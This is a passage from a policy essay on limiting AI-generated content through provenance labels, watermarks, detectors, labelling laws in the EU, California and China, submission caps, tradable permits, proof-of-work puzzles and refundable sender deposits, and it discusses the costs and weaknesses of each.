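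In the clutter formula that Zhang and Zhang use, a good label would lower β, which measures how much AI-generated content hurts readers. Halving β would halve both the penalty on readers and the matching tax. A regulator who set the tax before readers had labels would therefore need to cut it once they had them.

Labels could also supply the count of AI-generated items that a tax or a cap needs. But people have more reason to remove a label once it costs them money. If publishers owed 50 cents for every labeled image and a screenshot removed the label, bulk publishers would take screenshots to avoid the charge.

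### How the tools work and how they fail

Content Credentials is a system of signed metadata from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The coalition has hundreds of members, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Sony, according to a Washington Post article reposted by the AI Incident Database. When a camera or an AI generator saves a file, it attaches a record of how the file was made. It also computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the result with a secret key. Other software can then check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since.

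The provenance record is attached to the picture but isn't part of it, so a screenshot doesn't include it. And a valid signature proves only who signed the picture. In September 2025, Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image the camera had not taken.

Statistical watermarks are part of the content itself. In a method for text that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the generator divides its vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens before it picks each one, and slightly favours green. Readers don't notice, but a detector that knows the rule can count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time, the test is:

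z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds the number expected by chance. If 140 of 200 tokens are green, z is 5.7, and the chance that unmarked text would score as high is below one in 100 million. A 20-token comment with the same share of green tokens has a z of only 1.8, and about 6 percent of unmarked comments of that length would score as high. Paraphrasing also weakens the mark. If another model rewrites the 200-token text and only 110 green tokens remain, about one unmarked text in eleven would score as high.

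Google's SynthID watermarks text, images, audio and video. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI among SynthID's partners. But a watermark works only if the generator adds it. Users of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, could switch off its watermark by deleting a line of code.

People can read visible labels without special software, but the labels depend on an honest uploader or a platform that reads the hidden marks. They are also easy to crop or erase. OpenAI put a visible watermark on videos from its Sora app in 2025, and websites that removed it appeared within about a week.

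Other systems are meant to show that a person was involved. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, lets authors put a "Human Authored" mark on a book after they sign a statement that they wrote it themselves, apart from minor help such as spell-checking. World, a company that Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises to show that an account belongs to a unique person. The Guild relies on the author's word, and a person verified by World can still paste in generated text.

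### What a 1 percent error rate means

Detectors look for patterns that generators leave behind, so they need no cooperation from anyone. Suppose a site receives one million uploads, half human-made and half AI-generated, each from a different person. Its detector catches 95 percent of the AI-generated items and wrongly flags 1 percent of the human ones. It therefore catches 475,000 AI-generated items and misses 25,000. About 99 percent of its flags are right, but it still wrongly flags the work of 5,000 people.

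The same detector's flags would be less reliable on a site where AI-generated content is rare. If only 10,000 of the million uploads came from AI, it would flag 9,500 of them and 9,900 human works, so just over half of its flags would be wrong.

People who publish often also face a higher risk of being wrongly flagged. At a 1 percent error rate, someone who uploads 100 pieces has a 63 percent chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. In practice, the errors may fall repeatedly on the same people. Weixin Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61 percent of English essays by non-native speakers, but made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren.

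Some newer detectors are much better. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested four and found that only Pangram, the detector used in the studies of AI-written books, could keep false flags to 0.5 percent or less and still catch AI text reliably. At 0.5 percent, the site would wrongly flag 2,500 people. At the rate Deezer reports for its music detector, it would wrongly flag fewer than 50. But people can adapt to any detector, and Indicator reported in June 2026 that Pangram often misclassified AI text that rhymed.

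Even a correct flag doesn't show whether an item is good. If one in ten AI-generated uploads is worth having, a site that removed everything its detector flagged would lose 47,500 good AI-generated items, more than nine times the number of human works it removed by mistake. It would also keep nearly all the low-quality human work.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union, California and China all require some marking or labelling, but they put the duty on different people.

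| | EU: Article 50 of the AI Act | California: AI Transparency Act | China: labelling measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 | September 1, 2025 |
| AI providers | Add hidden marks to text, images, audio and video | Add hidden marks to images, audio and video | Add hidden marks and, for many kinds of output, visible ones |
| People who publish | Businesses label deepfakes and unreviewed text on public affairs | No general duty | Everyone declares AI-generated content |
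| Platforms | No duty under Article 50 | From January 2027, show the provenance data that files carry | Check files and label confirmed, possible and suspected AI content |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover | $5,000 per violation per day | Depends on other laws |

In the EU, AI providers must mark what their systems produce and give people a way to detect the marks. Providers of systems already on the market had four extra months to comply, until December 2, 2026. "Deployers", meaning businesses and others who use AI professionally, are responsible for visible labels. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, they must label deepfakes, as well as text that informs the public on matters such as politics or health. They don't have to label text if someone has reviewed its substance, not just its spelling,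 and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

A site like National Today would have to label its articles if it aimed them at European readers. An AI-written romance novel needs no visible label. "Shrimp Jesus", a series of Facebook images from 2024 that Weedon and colleagues describe, probably doesn't need one either, because few people would take the pictures for real. Spam networks made many of these images and later sent users to scam sites or pages full of ads. The EU's visible labels therefore address deception about where content comes from but do little to reduce its volume.

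The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set further limits. Platforms that only host other people's content are not deployers. Private individuals can post deepfakes on social media for non-professional reasons without a label, although the AI provider must still add a hidden mark. Providers don't have to mark source code, translations or grammar corrections.

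Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice as one way to show that they comply with the law. The code generally calls for several layers of hidden marks, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Google and Meta have signed it, but following it doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance.

California's act originally required AI providers with more than one million monthly users to put hidden marks in images, audio and video, and to offer a free tool to detect them. It did not cover AI-generated text, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), so it would have missed National Today's articles. On September 30, 2026, the state amended the act with immediate effect. The amendment drops the one-million-user threshold, narrows an exemption for media and entertainment, and rewrites the detection and provenance rules, according to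 Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

An earlier amendment, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), extends the act to platforms with more than two million monthly users. From January 2027, these platforms must check the content they distribute for standard provenance data, show users what they find, and not knowingly remove the data. From 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders must embed such data by default where this is technically feasible. A violation lasting a year would cost $1.8 million, which would hurt a start-up far more than Google.

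China's labelling measures put the most work on platforms. Platforms must read each file's metadata and add a visible label if it shows that AI made the content. If the metadata doesn't show this but the uploader declares AI use, the platform labels the item as possibly AI-generated. If neither indicates AI use but the platform finds traces of it, the platform labels the item as suspected AI-generated content. Users can ask an AI provider for output without a visible label, but they must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months. The measures also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels. They set no fines and leave penalties to existing laws.

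The "suspected" category lets a platform admit uncertainty instead of declaring someone's work AI-generated. But with the detector in the earlier example, the platform would still put 5,000 people under suspicion for every million uploads.

### How often platforms show the marks

Before these laws took effect in Europe and California, platforms labelled AI-generated content voluntarily and missed most of it. For an audit published in October 2025, Indicator uploaded 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos to Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third.

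A second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit.

The results depended on the generator, the platform and even the device the auditor used to upload a file. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), while Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to its own AI website's output. Labelling can work very well when both the generator and the platform follow the standard.

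The Washington Post got a worse result in October 2025 when it uploaded a Sora video to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and they had to open the description to see this.

Platforms' own totals don't show these gaps. TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion items, according to Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026), a blog post from an advertising company, but nobody outside TikTok knows how many it missed. The audits also used content from companies that had promised to mark it, so platforms would presumably catch less from people who try to hide that their posts are AI-generated.

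Some detection tools were also missing or could be fooled. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from 13 companies, found six, and fooled all but one of those. *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* (Gonzalez, 2026) also reported that tools were missing after the law took effect.

### What labels do to belief, engagement and sales

Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested labels on social media posts with 7,579 Americans in *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025). Every label reduced belief in the post's claim. But labels that only disclosed the use of AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post, so they might do little to slow its spread.

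Billo cites experiments at Copenhagen Business School in which emotional posts labelled as AI-generated drew much less emotional engagement than identical posts labelled as human-made. The human label may account for part of that gap by raising engagement.

Labels seem to work less well on arguments. In a 2025 experiment, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some people that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. Almost 95 percent of those who saw a label believed it, but the messages changed opinions by about the same amount in every group. One possible reason is that an argument's soundness, unlike a photograph's value as evidence, doesn't depend on where it came from.

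The effect of disclosure on sales varies by product. Disclosure lowered what people would pay for music but hardly changed what they would pay for short stories or simple computer games.

Labels can also mislead. Sandra Höltervennhoff and colleagues surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU for *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (2025). Labeling an AI-generated image made people less likely to believe the claim that came with it, whether the claim was true or false. When some images had labels, people were also more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made photographs. They apparently took the missing label as a sign that the claim was true, although it showed at most that the photograph was real.

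A missing label is weak evidence that an image is human-made. Suppose half of 100 images are AI-generated, and a platform labels a third of those, as in the first audit. That leaves about 33 AI-generated images unlabelled, along with the 50 human-made ones. An unlabelled image still has a 40 percent chance of being AI-generated, compared with 50 percent before the platform added labels.

### Who complies

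Honest users of large AI services often comply without doing anything, because the service adds the mark for them. Weedon and colleagues describe Indicator's distinction between "expressive" and "deceptive" slop. Makers of expressive slop usually label their fantasies prominently, and their audiences mostly know what they are looking at. Deceptive slop may carry no label, so voluntary labels appear mainly on content that is less likely to mislead readers anyway.

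Spammers can run an open model on their own computers and leave out the watermark. The EU's rules cover open-source AI systems but not a model on its own, which a person has to build into a system before using it. A spammer who does so may have a legal duty to mark the output, but authorities would have to find the spammer to enforce it. From January 2027, California will bar websites that offer AI systems for download from knowingly providing ones that don't add the required marks. The ban won't affect copies people already have, and users can edit the code of a compliant system after downloading it.

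Creators who disclose AI use can lose sales. A musician who admits to using AI may earn less per song than one who hides it. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample, none of the e-books with AI text carried a disclosure.

Labels still help identify content from some careless producers. Many bulk publishers use ordinary commercial tools and may not bother to remove a mark that does them no harm. They have a reason to remove it once platforms demote marked content or pay less for it, so a platform that wants accurate labels may have to avoid penalising labelled content.

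### When to label human work instead

A label for human work puts the effort on the people who gain from it. An illustrator whose customers want hand-drawn pictures has a reason to prove how she works, while a spammer has no reason to disclose AI use. Labeling human work also doesn't require tracking down every open model. It is most useful where buyers care about origin and most of the supply is AI-generated. If 95 of 100 new items come from AI, a site needs five human labels instead of 95 AI labels. Using fewer labels would also ease a concern Meta raised when it signed the EU code, that a growing array of labels would overwhelm people (PPC Land, 2026).

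A "human-made" label must be unprofitable to fake. Suppose the label adds $100 to a book's earnings, and a false claim has a 10 percent chance of discovery. The penalty must then exceed $1,000 to deter cheating. An author with a reputation could lose that much, but someone who publishes under 21 pen names could abandon one and keep publishing under the others. A certifier could ask for drafts or recordings of the work in progress, though this takes honest authors' time, and an AI might learn to produce convincing drafts.

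News photography is one of the better cases for provenance rules. A signed record from the camera gives an editor positive evidence of where and when a picture was taken, and a newspaper that relies on such pictures has a reason to preserve the record. In hiring, a short supervised writing test could give employers similar evidence about applicants whose letters they now suspect are AI-written.

Proof of a human author can also expose people who need anonymity, such as the Venezuelan journalists who used AI news anchors to protect themselves. California's rules reduce this risk by requiring platforms to show data about the device or AI system, but not data that could identify the user.

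A human label may do harm where the origin of the work doesn't matter. The curl team, for instance, would miss real flaws if it read only reports certified as human-written. A more useful label would certify that someone had reproduced the flaw before sending the report.

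## Could caps, tradable permits or sender deposits limit the volume?

A tax sets the price of publishing one more item and lets producers decide how much to publish. With tradable permits, a regulator instead fixes the total volume, issues that many permits, and lets producers trade them. The Canadian economist John Dales proposed such markets for water pollution in *Pollution, Property and Prices* (1968), and David Montgomery proved in 1972 that they can reach a given limit at the lowest total cost.

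Suppose two publishers each put out 1,000 junk pages a day, and a regulator wants to halve the total. The first earns 10 cents a page and the second 60 cents. If each has to drop 500 pages, they lose $50 and $300 a day. If the regulator instead gives each of them daily permits for 500 pages, the second can buy all of the first's for, say, 30 cents a page. The first then publishes nothing and the second keeps publishing 1,000 pages. The total still falls to 1,000 pages, but the lost profit is $100 instead of $350, and both publishers are better off than under the equal cut.

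Trading is less attractive if the pages do unequal harm. If a search filter catches all of the first publisher's pages, while each of the second's wastes 80 cents' worth of readers' time, the trade raises the damage from $400 to $800 a day. That $400 increase is more than the $250 the trade saves. Higher-earning pages often have more readers, so permits could easily end up with the publishers who waste the most time. Smoke also does more harm in some places than in others, and Montgomery dealt with this by giving each place its own permits. The web equivalent of a place is a position in a feed or a search result, which a platform assigns only after publication.

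### When a cap beats a tax

A regulator who knew everything could reach the same result with a tax or a cap. Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) which one does better when the regulator is unsure what it costs producers to cut back:

gain from using a tax instead of a cap = σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

Here b is how fast the damage from one more item rises as volume grows, c is how fast the cost of cutting one more item rises as producers cut deeper, and σ² reflects the regulator's uncertainty about that cost. A cap is better than a price when b is larger than c. Uncertainty about the damage is the bigger problem with AI-generated content, but it makes both instruments less accurate and doesn't by itself favour either.

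A cap works well in cases like a volunteer queue. Suppose volunteers can check ten reports a week, and each report beyond the tenth delays urgent work and does $500 of harm. They charge $20 a report, expecting ten a week. Then AI makes reports easier to write, 30 arrive in a week, and the extra 20 do $10,000 of harm. A cap of ten would have prevented that harm, and if no sender gains more than $50 from a report, the excluded senders would have lost at most $1,000.

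In a crowded feed, each new item might do viewers 5 cents of harm in total, no matter how many items are already there. A charge of 5 cents per item is then right even if the regulator has misjudged producers' costs, while a cap set too low blocks items worth more than the harm they do. In Zhang and Zhang's clutter formula, the damage from one more item falls as volume grows, which strengthens the case for a tax unless it is best to allow no items or to set no limit.

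The queue example also leaves out what the excluded reports might contain. At curl in spring 2026, at least 15 percent of reports described real vulnerabilities. At that rate, a cap that excluded 20 unread reports a week would exclude about three that described real vulnerabilities.

### What a content permit would need

No government seems to run a permit scheme for content. Regulators would first need a unit to count, and if they counted pages, publishers could merge ten into one. They would also need a way to measure output. The American market in sulphur dioxide permits, which began in 1995, relied on instruments inside power-plant smokestacks, but web pages don't pass through a shared point where they could be measured, and AI detectors make mistakes. No one knows what the cap should be either, because researchers haven't found a volume at which the harm suddenly increases.

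Someone would also have to decide who gets the permits. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, describe the simplest free method, called grandfathering:

allowance = γ × past output

γ is a fraction below one. If γ were a half, National Today's 850,000 pages would have earned it 425,000 permits, which it could have sold, while a local paper with 5,000 pages would have received 2,500. Publishers who expected such a scheme would also have a reason to publish more beforehand. The alternative, benchmarking, compares each company's pollution with its useful output. For content, officials would have to judge what is useful. An auction avoids both problems but favours publishers with money.

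In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi propose capping the computing that AI companies use, to save energy and help smaller developers compete. The plan isn't meant to limit content. They estimate that a 750-token exchange with a model of half a trillion parameters takes about 800 trillion calculations. A model with a hundredth as many parameters would need roughly a hundredth as much computing, so a publisher who switched to it could produce about 100 times as many pages under the same cap.

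A content cap is most practical inside a company, where the employer can count documents and set the rules. Rinesi, writing about AI in office software, suggests limiting how many words and slides employees can send their colleagues each month, perhaps without letting them trade their allowances. Reading time is roughly proportional to length, so a cap would at least limit it. Rinesi concedes that 70 slides can be better than five if they are the right ones, but doubts that companies are good at judging which slides are right.

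### A state ceiling on publication

Governments have limited publishing before. An English decree of 1637 allowed only 20 master printers, apart from those of the king and the universities, and press licensing ended for good in 1695.

In the United States, a permit scheme would probably violate the First Amendment. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending partly because they reduced the quantity of expression. In *Watchtower Bible & Tract Society v. Village of Stratton* (2002), it rejected a rule requiring a permit to promote a cause door to door, even though the permits were free. A content permit would both limit quantity and require permission in advance. The government could reply that people may still write as much as they like without AI, but officials would then have to determine who had used it.

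Courts have been more tolerant of limits that recipients choose themselves. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders order a company to stop mailing them advertisements they considered sexually provocative. A deposit that people set for their own inbox is closer to that law than to a national cap.

### Limits that private gatekeepers have set

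Private gatekeepers don't face these constitutional constraints, and they can count submissions as they arrive. Amazon's limit of three new books a day, introduced in September 2023, allows an account 1,095 books a year, so the novelist who released more than 200 in a year could have used a single account. Amazon said at the time that the limit would affect very few publishers. Even so, monthly e-book releases reached three times their earlier level by late 2025.

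Research funders and archives later turned to caps as well. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced a limit on grant applications in July 2025, after one researcher submitted more than 40 in a single round. Jones (2026) reported in November 2026, in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?*, that arXiv had decided to cap individuals' submissions.

Computer science conferences now have some of the most detailed limits. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, restricts both prolific authors and papers submitted without a qualified reviewer. CVPR's *2027 Author Guidelines* do the same for computer vision, and STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* sets a much lower limit for theoretical computer science.

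| Gatekeeper | Limit | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3 new books a day per account | September 2023 |
| NIH | 6 applications a year per lead researcher | September 2025 |
| CVPR | 25 papers per author | 2025 conference |
| CVPR | 1 paper per author if no author is an eligible reviewer | 2027 conference |
| ICLR | 20 papers per author, and 1 if no author is a qualified reviewer | 2027 conference |
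| STOC | 5 papers per author | 2027 conference |

High limits affect few people. Fewer than 0.2 percent of authors had submitted more than 20 papers to the previous ICLR, and the organisers say they would have chosen a lower limit if they hadn't worried about junior researchers whose supervisors add themselves as co-authors. According to STOC, ICLR still received about 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 the year before. There might have been more without the limits, but the limits didn't stop the growth.

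The rule on papers with no author qualified to review would have affected more submissions, about 8 percent of those to ICLR 2026. About 20 percent of submissions had no such author, and about 40 percent of those came from people who had submitted several. The rule would have blocked fewer than it affected, since each author could keep one.

In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) simulated a version of this rule and found that it blocked 3.6 percent of papers and saved about 4 percent of reviewers' time. Authors who entered the field in the latest cycle made up 29 percent of the pool but led 76 percent of the blocked papers. A much stricter limit of two papers per lead author saved 24 percent of reviewers' time but also kept about 6 percent of the best papers from being submitted.

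In the simulation, newcomers are as able as everyone else. ICLR's figures suggest the papers in question are weaker on average. Its organisers rejected a quarter of them without full review in 2026 and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. The rule may therefore screen out more bad work than it does in the simulation. It would still turn away good papers, because some of these submissions were excellent.

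Authors can also get around the limits. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) argues that a cap may mostly change whose names appear on a paper. Many people are listed on a large number of ICLR submissions, but very few are first or last author on that many, so they could take their names off the less important ones without withdrawing any. The reviewer rule instead tempts authors to add names. ICLR acknowledges that a qualified researcher can lend his name to strangers' papers as a "gift" author, in effect selling them a permit. Dales would have wanted permits to be traded, but ICLR treats this trade as misconduct because it wants each author to have contributed to the work.

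### Paying with computer time

A gatekeeper can require something of the sender for each message instead of limiting how much people send. *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed requiring computation. The sender's computer combines the message, the recipient's address and the time into a number, then solves a puzzle based on it. The recipient's computer checks the answer and discards the message if the answer is wrong or the time is out of date.

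The puzzle has to be slow to solve and quick to check, and solving a million puzzles must take nearly a million times as much work as solving one. Dwork and Naor's simplest version uses remainders. For example, the sender might have to find a number whose square leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. One answer is 6, because 36 is 23 plus 13. With a divisor more than 300 digits long, finding an answer takes about 1,000 multiplications, while checking it takes one.

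If a sender's computer must spend ten seconds solving a puzzle for each message, someone writing to a friend barely notices, but a spammer with one computer needs 116 days to send a million messages. Known correspondents would skip the puzzle. Approved bulk senders, such as conference organisers, would pay a fee to an agent who holds a secret shortcut for solving the puzzles.

In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable. A spammer's computer cost up to $1 a day to run, and the spammer might want another $1 a day in income. At 0.1 cents a message, the highest price advertisers had paid, the spammer would have to send 2,000 messages a day to earn that $2. To keep the spammer below that number, the puzzle for each message would have to take 43 seconds.

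Spammers who hijack other people's computers don't pay for the machines. If they controlled a million machines, cutting spam to 1 percent of legitimate email would require limiting each one to 250 messages a day, with a puzzle that takes 346 seconds per message. The average legitimate sender's computer sent about 60 emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so it would spend almost six hours a day on puzzles. Laurie and Clayton also studied about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Depending on the puzzle, 5 to 13 percent of them sent more email in an hour than their computers could have solved puzzles for. An article on CircleID, a site about internet policy, reports that Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines had made the idea unusable.

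The same article describes a proposal by Jean Camp and Debin Liu to vary the puzzle's difficulty by the sender's reputation. More than 95 percent of machines that suddenly start sending email are sending spam, so new senders would get hard puzzles and established ones easy puzzles. This spares most honest senders but burdens newcomers.

Puzzles returned in 2025 as a defence against AI crawlers. A program called Anubis makes a visitor's browser solve one before it can load a page. This makes a crawler's operator use more electricity, whereas payment per crawl charges the operator money. That August, the security researcher Tavis Ormandy estimated that a crawler could, within minutes and at almost no cost, solve enough puzzles to enter every site using Anubis. The code-hosting site Codeberg reported the same month that crawlers had begun solving them. Harder puzzles would slow down crawlers,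 but also readers with cheap phones.

### Deposits that honest senders get back

Puzzles and stamps impose the same burden per message on honest and dishonest senders. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposes an attention bond, a charge that depends on what the recipient thinks of the message. The recipient announces the deposit that strangers must post. After reading a message, she decides whether to keep the sender's deposit or return it. She can exempt people she wants to hear from again.

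The sender knows what the message contains before the recipient does, and can guess how likely she is to keep the deposit. A sender writes only if:

gain from delivery > sending cost + p × deposit

p is the chance of losing the deposit. The table applies this to five invented senders who face a deposit of 50 cents and have no other costs.

| Sender | Gain from delivery | Chance of losing the deposit | Expected loss | Sends? |
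|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former colleague | $2 | 2% | 1 cent | Yes |
| Charity volunteer | 5 cents | 6% | 3 cents | Yes |
| Seller with an AI-written pitch | 20 cents | 80% | 40 cents | No |
| Ordinary spammer | 0.1 cents | 99% | 49.5 cents | No |
| Fraudster | $5 | 99% | 49.5 cents | Yes |

A flat charge of 10 cents would stop the volunteer and let the sales pitch through, while the deposit does the reverse. The deposit doesn't stop the fraudster, who expects to earn more than that, but the recipient at least gets 50 cents.

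Deposits can do better than a perfect filter. Suppose a message takes 3 cents' worth of the reader's time but is worth 50 cents to the sender. A filter that blocks everything the reader dislikes would block this message, even though both could gain if the sender paid her to read it. A deposit makes that payment possible.

Recipients may set the deposit too high, however. In the simplest version of Loder and colleagues' model, the recipient always keeps the deposit. Suppose senders' gains are spread evenly between zero and 20 cents, and the average message costs the recipient 4 cents more than it is worth to her. The best charge for society is 4 cents, and senders then deliver 80 percent of their messages. The recipient gains most by charging 12 cents, which reduces deliveries to 40 percent. A well-chosen tax would be better in this case, but it would be the same for everyone, while each recipient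 can set her own deposit.

Recipients have reasons to return deposits. They can use a refund to show a sender that they want to stay in touch, and a reputation for fairness attracts people who stand to gain little. A magazine that kept every deposit would also lose good writers to a competitor that didn't, though a famous magazine could keep more deposits without driving writers away.

There is little evidence on how deposits work in practice. Loder and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Robert Kraut and others in which email stamps made people send fewer messages and choose recipients more carefully. Recipients, however, didn't treat the postage as a sign that a message was valuable. LinkedIn has run something close to a deposit since 2015. Members buy credits to message strangers and get a credit back if the recipient replies within 90 days, even to say no. Unlike in the attention bond,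 the recipient gets nothing when the sender loses a credit.

Critics of the attention bond worried most about theft. Lim (2008) pointed out in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam* that hijacked computers could make the scheme infeasible, because someone who controls another person's machine may be able to spend that person's deposits. The blog *Internet and e-mail policy and practice* predicted that the system would cost billions of dollars to build and become a constant source of fraud. With AI, a swindler could also run thousands of convincing fake inboxes to attract honest senders and keep their deposits.

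### A deposit on bug reports

Deposits are easier to run where one organisation already receives every submission and pays for good ones. curl's bug bounty paid an average of about $1,220 per real vulnerability. Suppose curl had also taken a $50 deposit with each report and returned it only if the vulnerability was real. A reporter with a 1 percent chance of being right would have expected to earn about $12 in rewards and lose $49.50 in deposits. Anyone who put their chances below about 4 percent would have stayed away, while someone with a 50 percent chance could still have expected to gain $585.

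A larger deposit is riskier. A deposit of $260 would about match what each report cost the curl team in time. But even in the good years before 2025, only 15 percent of reports described real vulnerabilities, and the average reporter would have lost $38 with that deposit. Another 19 percent of reports described ordinary bugs. If curl had refunded those deposits too, the average reporter would have gained $11, so the refund rule matters as much as the size of the deposit.

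Daniel Stenberg considered charging a refundable fee to submit reports to curl in July 2025. He expected it to slow down bad reports but thought it was hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to handle the money. curl ended its rewards instead. A deposit would make even less sense without a reward, because someone who found a real flaw would have to risk money to report it.

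### Fees for papers and job applications

The clearest recent trial of a fee is at the AI conference IJCAI-ECAI 2026. Its *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) charged $100 for each paper submitted, unless none of the paper's authors appeared on any other submission. The money goes to reviewers, whom IJCAI's *PPI Reviewer Benefits* divides into gold, silver and bronze tiers. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that a paper takes three reviewers two hours each. That time is worth $450 at the $75 an hour assumed for curl, so the fee covers less than a quarter of it. The organisers promised to assess the results, but there don't seem to be any public figures on whether people submitted fewer papers.

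*Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) supports fees as a defence against automated flooding. At the IJCAI-ECAI rate of $100 per paper, submitting a thousand machine-written papers would cost $100,000. But an author's first paper is free, so someone could avoid most of that cost by inventing a new author for each paper, unless the conference checks who its authors are.

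Since 2019, the freelance marketplace Upwork has charged workers to apply for jobs, in credits that cost 15 cents each. A refundable deposit would need a careful rule for who gets it back. The average coding job on Freelancer.com drew 29 applications, so if only the winner got a refund, 28 people would lose their deposits even if all of them were qualified. To avoid this, the employer would have to refund everyone who made a serious application, which means reading every application.

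### Who can afford to be a stranger?

A $100 fee is trivial for a large laboratory but may be weeks of income for a student in a poor country. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* raises this objection to its own proposal. Refunding the fee for good papers partly solves the problem, but authors still have to find the money first and risk losing it if a reviewer misjudges their work. A writer who sent different stories to 20 magazines, each with a $10 deposit, would have $200 tied up until the editors read them.

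New senders also face a higher chance of losing a deposit. Editors may recognise an established writer's name but mistake a newcomer's awkward English for machine output, as some detectors do. If that raises the newcomer's chance of losing a $10 deposit from 5 to 30 percent, her expected cost goes from 50 cents to $3, even if her story is just as good. Free first submissions and fee waivers help if bulk senders can't claim them under many names.

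Some conferences ask authors to risk their reputation instead. ICLR publishes rejected papers with their authors' names. STOC will post all submissions publicly for 2027, and it has added a video requirement because it wants speakers who understand their results. The risk to reputation is no greater for a poor researcher than for a rich one, but it does little to deter someone who submits under a false name.

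Submitting a paper could also require work instead of money. Arbuzov and colleagues propose that one author of each paper review other people's work, for an average of 3.4 hours per submission. Someone who submitted 100 papers would have to spend 340 hours reviewing. In their simulation, this and a new way of ranking papers cut the expert time per paper from six hours to 3.4, and the supply of reviewers grew with the number of papers. The result assumes that these authors judge papers as well as today's reviewers do and that they do the reading themselves, but ICLR's organisers already have trouble with reviewers who leave it to AI.
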